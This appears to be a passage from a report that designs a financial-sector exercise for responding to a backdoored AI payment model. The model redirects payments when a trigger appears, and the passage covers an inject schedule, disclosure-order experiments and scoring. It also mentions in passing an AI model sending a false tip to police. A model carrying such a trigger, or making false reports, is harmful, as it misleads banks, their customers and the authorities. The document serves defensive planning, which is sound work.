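SIMEX 22 lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms, according to QA Financial's *UK market organises major op resilience exercise*. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) simulated an infrastructure failure that forced the whole sector to shut down and restart. Everyone would notice such a failure, so these exercises are little help in predicting how firms would discover a fault that leaves every system running.

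The best precedent for running one scenario at many organisations at once comes from clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world rehearsed the default of the same fictional member at the same time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026). Many of their real members took part. The exercise didn't involve AI, but it shows that dozens of competing firms in different countries can play one scenario together. An EU exercise in June 2026 involved more people, with some 5,000 experts practising their response to attacks on rail and shipping, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026).

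Financial authorities have only recently begun to plan exercises about AI. *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the G7's authorities rehearsed their response to a cyber incident and adopted a plan to hold such exercises more often. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI in October.

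Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes three British exercises. In October 2026 the financial sector simulated disruption at a global cloud provider. In December the authorities were due to practise coordinating their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The Bank of England will then include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of firms' ability to keep services running. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that AI is tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers, a reason for testing that applies well to a compromised model.

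No published description of these exercises mentions a model that someone had tampered with. CISA's second scenario may have included one, and the upcoming British exercises could. But no published result shows how long a warning about a compromised model takes to reach the firms that run it, or whether the order of the warnings changes what they do.

### Whether 72% of banks lack kill switches

In *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Crosman (2026) covered a survey of American bankers for American Banker. A kill switch is a prepared way to stop a model at once. The headline goes well beyond what the survey found, making it appear that many banks could neither stop a compromised model nor report it.

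In April 2026, the survey for Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared". Regulatory reporting of AI failures got 37.83% and kill-switch protocols got 34.35%, which add up to the 72% in the headline. The other respondents chose putting things right for customers or preparing for hostile attacks.

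Someone at a bank with a good kill switch could still choose it as the weakest of the four, so the answer does not mean that the bank has none. An even spread of answers would have given these two 50% between them, even if every bank were perfectly prepared. Each respondent counted towards only one answer, so nobody said that their bank lacked both. The percentages also count people, several of whom may work for the same bank. A Wolters Kluwer press release (2026) added to the confusion by describing the second answer as kill-switch protocols that "aren't in place". The company sells compliance products to banks, so it has an interest in an alarming figure.

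The survey suggests that bankers worry more about reporting and stopping an AI failure than about the other two tasks. A bank with a compromised payment model would have to do both on the first day. The same respondents were less concerned about many firms relying on similar models, which 21% chose as the dependency that brings the most systemic risk. In an exercise, each bank can replace these opinions with evidence by timing how long it takes to switch off its model in a test system, then filling in the real report form.

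### A schedule of ten injects

The exercise can use 24 firms to represent the 300 in the invented case, in roughly the same proportions. Sixteen use the online service, five run the model as published and three run derivatives. Five of the 24 are EU financial firms. The provider, the model hub, a coordinator and a financial supervisor each have their own team, while controllers play the researcher, the reporter and the customers.

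The provider's team may warn anyone at any time, because the order of its warnings is one of the exercise's results. Times are given in hours after the researcher's report.

| Hour | Recipient | Inject | Decision it forces | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provider | The researcher sends the model's answers to one payment request, with and without the trigger | Whom to tell before the checks are finished | Tell the coordinator and the hub; save the weights and logs; draft a notice |
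| 60 | Four online firms | A software vendor inside the embargo privately warns its largest customers | Whether to act on an unconfirmed warning, and whether to share it | Compare payments with the payer's instructions; ask the vendor who else may know |
| 68 | One of those four, a bank | The supervisor asks whether the bank knows of any problem with the model | Whether the embargo limits the answer | Answer truthfully; tell the vendor; log the time |
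| 72 | Provider | Its tests find the trigger in versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Whom to warn, and in what order | Warn customers and publish a limited notice at once |
| 8 hours after the public learns | Five firms with unmodified copies | The hub's list of bad files gives the hash of clean version 2.0 in place of version 2.1 | Whether to believe the hash or the version number | Keep 2.1 switched off; report the error |
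| 108 | One online bank | A log search finds a payment to the wrong account | Whether the incident is major, and whether to tell the provider | Classify it; notify the supervisor; tell the provider within the hour |
| 112 | Provider | A reporter has the model's name and will publish at hour 120 | Whether to publish first | Publish a notice before the story |
| 120 | All teams | The story appears; four hours later a stranger posts the trigger online | How to find copies under other names | Search inventories for the model and its derivatives; switch off any copies |
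| 132 | Provider and one firm with a derivative | The hub matches weights in a renamed model to version 2.1 | Who warns the other users of the renamed model | Ask its maker to forward the warning; check payments since installation |
| 144 | Provider | New tests clear version 2.2; the first test used a mislabelled file | How to withdraw half of a warning | Send the correction to everyone who received the warning |

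The private warning at hour 60 tests what happens when large customers hear first. Evaluators should record whether the four firms protect themselves and whether any asks permission to warn its own customers. The other firms should learn after the exercise that these four were warned first, because the other firms' reaction is useful evidence about fairness.

The supervisor's question is realistic. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators were already asking banks how they used advanced models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank makes a serious mistake if it tells its supervisor "no" because it promised a vendor it would keep quiet, and it is better to make that mistake in an exercise than in a real incident.

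Because the hash is wrong, a firm with version 2.1 finds no match and may keep using a compromised model, while a firm with version 2.0 finds a match and switches off a sound one. The inject has no fixed hour because a list of bad files would confuse firms if nobody had told them about the model. Controllers also need a reserve version of the reporter's call in case the provider has already published its notice. In that version, the reporter asks for the trigger word, and the provider should refuse to give it.

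The retraction tests whether a correction reaches every firm that received the original warning. Evaluators can count the firms that received the warning but not the correction. Some of them may have switched off version 2.2 and lost business, and a bank that ran only that version may have reported a major incident that it now has to reclassify. When the correction arrives, a firm should ask what the new tests covered before switching 2.2 back on, since the provider has just admitted that its previous tests were wrong.

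### The same facts in a different order

This schedule shows which order a provider's team chooses, but not how much the order matters. A team that publishes early may also write clearer warnings, so evaluators could not tell whether the timing or the clarity had helped. To isolate the effect of order, controllers have to play the provider themselves and send every firm the same messages in a sequence fixed in advance.

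Such a comparison needs about 48 firms, roughly as many as took part in SIMEX 22. Organisers first sort them into 24 pairs, which should match firms that use the model in the same way, are of similar size, work in the same industry and have had similar practice with a fallback. They then toss a coin to decide which firm in each pair goes to which group.

| Hour | Warning-first group | Story-first group |
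|---|---|---|
| 72 | Provider's warning | Newspaper story |
| 96 | Newspaper story | Provider's warning |
| 108 | A customer reports a missing payment | A customer reports a missing payment |
| 120 | Play stops | Play stops |

From hour 96, both groups have the same information and have had the same time to act since the first message. Both groups must receive identical texts, so the story cannot mention whether the provider has commented. The groups should play at the same time and have no contact, so that a player in one group cannot warn a friend in the other.

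The simplest test is to see which firm in each pair stopped using the model first. If the order of disclosure made no difference, each firm would have an even chance of stopping first, and a split of 18 to 6 or wider across the 24 pairs would occur only about 2% of the time. A result that lopsided would be good evidence that order matters. A result of 15 to 9 would be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. Organisers should decide what counts as a clear result before play begins.

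Swapping the two messages also makes the story-first group wait 24 hours longer for the provider's warning, which contains the version numbers and instructions. That group might therefore do worse because of the delay and not because it heard from the press first. A third group of 24 firms can separate these explanations. It receives nothing until the provider's warning at hour 96, and sees the story only when play stops. If it performs as badly as the story-first group, the delay probably explains the result. If it does better, the story itself probably did harm, perhaps by sending staff to look for the wrong thing. If it does worse, an early story is better than silence.

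Organisers could compare other sequences in the same way, for instance by having the supervisor's question arrive before the warning in one group and after it in another. Each comparison needs new firms or a new scenario, because previous players already know about the trigger.

### Four measures

The share of firms warned within 24 hours of confirmation is the number warned by hour 96 divided by the number that run the model. A firm counts as warned only when someone who can stop the model has read a message that lets the firm recognise its own copy. A notice that names the original model does not count if the firm knows its derivative only by another name.

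The share that learned from the press is the percentage of firms whose first such message was the newspaper story or came from someone repeating it. The two shares may not add up to 100%, because some firms hear late from the hub or a sharing body.

Organisers should measure the time from awareness to classification for each of the five financial firms. It starts when someone at the firm first reads a warning about the model and ends when the firm records its decision on whether it has a major incident. Organisers should report the slowest time as well as the median. If a firm is still undecided when the exercise ends, they should include its elapsed time and mark it as incomplete, because leaving it out would make the sector look faster than it was.

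Agreement between reports shows whether a supervisor could tell that they describe one event. Evaluators take a fact that should be the same in every report, such as the affected version, and compare the reports two at a time. With k reports there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so five reports make ten. If four banks name version 2.1 and the fifth gives only the name of its derivative, six of the ten pairs agree, or 60%. Evaluators should leave out losses and times of awareness, which are expected to differ between banks. They should also check each fact against the master list, because five banks that copied the same wrong hash would agree perfectly.

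### Scoring two play-throughs

In this invented example, two sets of 24 firms play the schedule with different provider teams. In the early-notice run, the provider starts testing an older version of the model before it has confirmed the trigger, and at hour 72 it writes to its customers and publishes a notice. In the customer-list run, the provider tells only its online customers, at hour 96, and everyone else finds out from the newspaper.

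The letters in the table come from the state model of disclosure described earlier. A replacement counts as deployed (D) when 22 of the 24 firms have switched to it or to their own fallback.

| | Early-notice run | Customer-list run |
|---|---|---|
| Provider learns of the trigger (V) | Hour 0 | Hour 0 |
| Clean version ready (F) | Hour 64 | Hour 98 |
| Public learns (P) | Hour 72 | Hour 120 |
| 22 firms have switched (D) | Hour 100 | Hour 140 |
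| First altered payment found (A) | Hour 108 | Hour 108 |
| Trigger posted online (X) | Hour 124 | Hour 124 |
| Preferred orderings achieved | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Firms warned by hour 96 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Firms that learned from the press | 1 of 24 (4%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Median time from awareness to classification | 9 hours | 14 hours |
| Agreement on the affected version | 60% | 30% |

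The early-notice run satisfies eight of the nine preferences that put V, F and D before P, X and A. It misses only D before P, because the public learned of the problem while firms were still switching. It also has P before X and P before A, for a total of ten. The customer-list run scores six for having V and F before P, X and A, and one more for having P before X, for a total of seven. It earns none of the three points for D because its firms switched too late.

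The script fixes five of the twelve orderings. Every team gets three points because the provider always learns first, and a fourth because the public always learns before the stranger posts the trigger. Every team misses a fifth point because the trigger always appears after the first altered payment. Players can influence only the other seven orderings, on which the early-notice run scores six and the customer-list run scores three. These scores show the gap between the runs more fairly than the totals of ten and seven.

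A single score also hides which type of firm did badly. In the customer-list run, all 16 online firms had switched by hour 104, before anyone found an altered payment and before the newspaper story. Scored by themselves, they achieve ten of the twelve orderings, the same as the early-notice run, while the eight firms with downloaded copies achieve seven. Organisers should therefore score each type of firm separately, as CERT/CC does with vendors.

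The two scores of ten do not represent equally good disclosure. In the customer-list run, the online firms gained the point for D before P because the provider kept the public uninformed while eight other firms used a compromised model. In the early-notice run, the provider gave up that point to reach firms it could not identify. Waiting would not have earned the point, because the provider's customer list contained only 16 firms and D requires 22. The share of firms warned and the share that learned from the press show this difference, so organisers should always publish both with the ordering score.

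### Objections and changes to the design

Players in an exercise know that something is about to go wrong, so they watch their inboxes, treat every odd message as important, and probably react faster than usual. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police sat in a spam folder, which would be unlikely to happen to an inject. Organisers can reduce the problem by telling firms only that the exercise will start sometime within a month, and by sending harmless supplier notices alongside the real injects. They can also send a routine message to each firm's security address some weeks beforehand, see how long it takes someone to open it, and add that delay to the firm's times. Even then, the times should count as a best case. The comparison between matched groups is less affected, because both groups expect trouble equally.

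Compressed time is a bigger problem for measuring whether players meet deadlines. If organisers fit 144 hours of events into an eight-hour day, each hour of play stands for 18 hours. DORA's four-hour limit for notifying a supervisor then lasts 13 minutes, and its 24-hour limit lasts 80 minutes. In a session as short as CISA's first exercise, the four-hour limit would last less than seven minutes. Nobody can write a report or reach a director that quickly, so players say "we would notify the supervisor" and move on, and the evaluators don't learn whether they could.

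Ideally, organisers would run the exercise in real time for a week. Most teams would receive only a few messages a day and could do their normal work in between. If the researcher's report arrives at 09:00 on a Monday, the bank finds its altered payment at 21:00 on Friday and the newspaper story appears at 09:00 on Saturday, so the exercise also tests weekend cover. If a week is too expensive, organisers can play hours 72 to 80 in real time on one day and hours 108 to 116 on the next, which takes as long as SIMEX 22. Players can discuss the other injects in a tabletop exercise, where evaluators should record their decisions but not their speed. This shorter version could not produce all the figures in the table of results.

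The people who would make the decisions in a real incident may be missing from the exercise. Security staff often attend without the company's lawyers and guess what the lawyers would allow. This could distort the results more than the other two problems, because lawyers affect the order of disclosure as well as its speed. A provider's lawyer might insist on telling large customers first because their contracts require it, or refuse to publish anything before the insurer has agreed. Each team should have a real lawyer on call, at least for the supervisor's question, the confirmation and the reporter's call. Teams should get the approvals they would need in a real incident before sending any notice or report. If a lawyer can't take part, evaluators can add the time that similar approvals took in the firm's past incidents, though this corrects only the speed of disclosure, not the order.

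Providers are harder to recruit, since they may not want to rehearse their own failure in front of customers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined CISA's first exercise, so some AI companies will take part if a public body invites them. When a provider declines, controllers can play its part using the real contract, including its notice period, and delays taken from real cases. Even without the provider's management, each customer can arrange with the provider's support staff to call the emergency number on a Saturday and record how long it takes to reach someone who can say which version of the model the customer is using.
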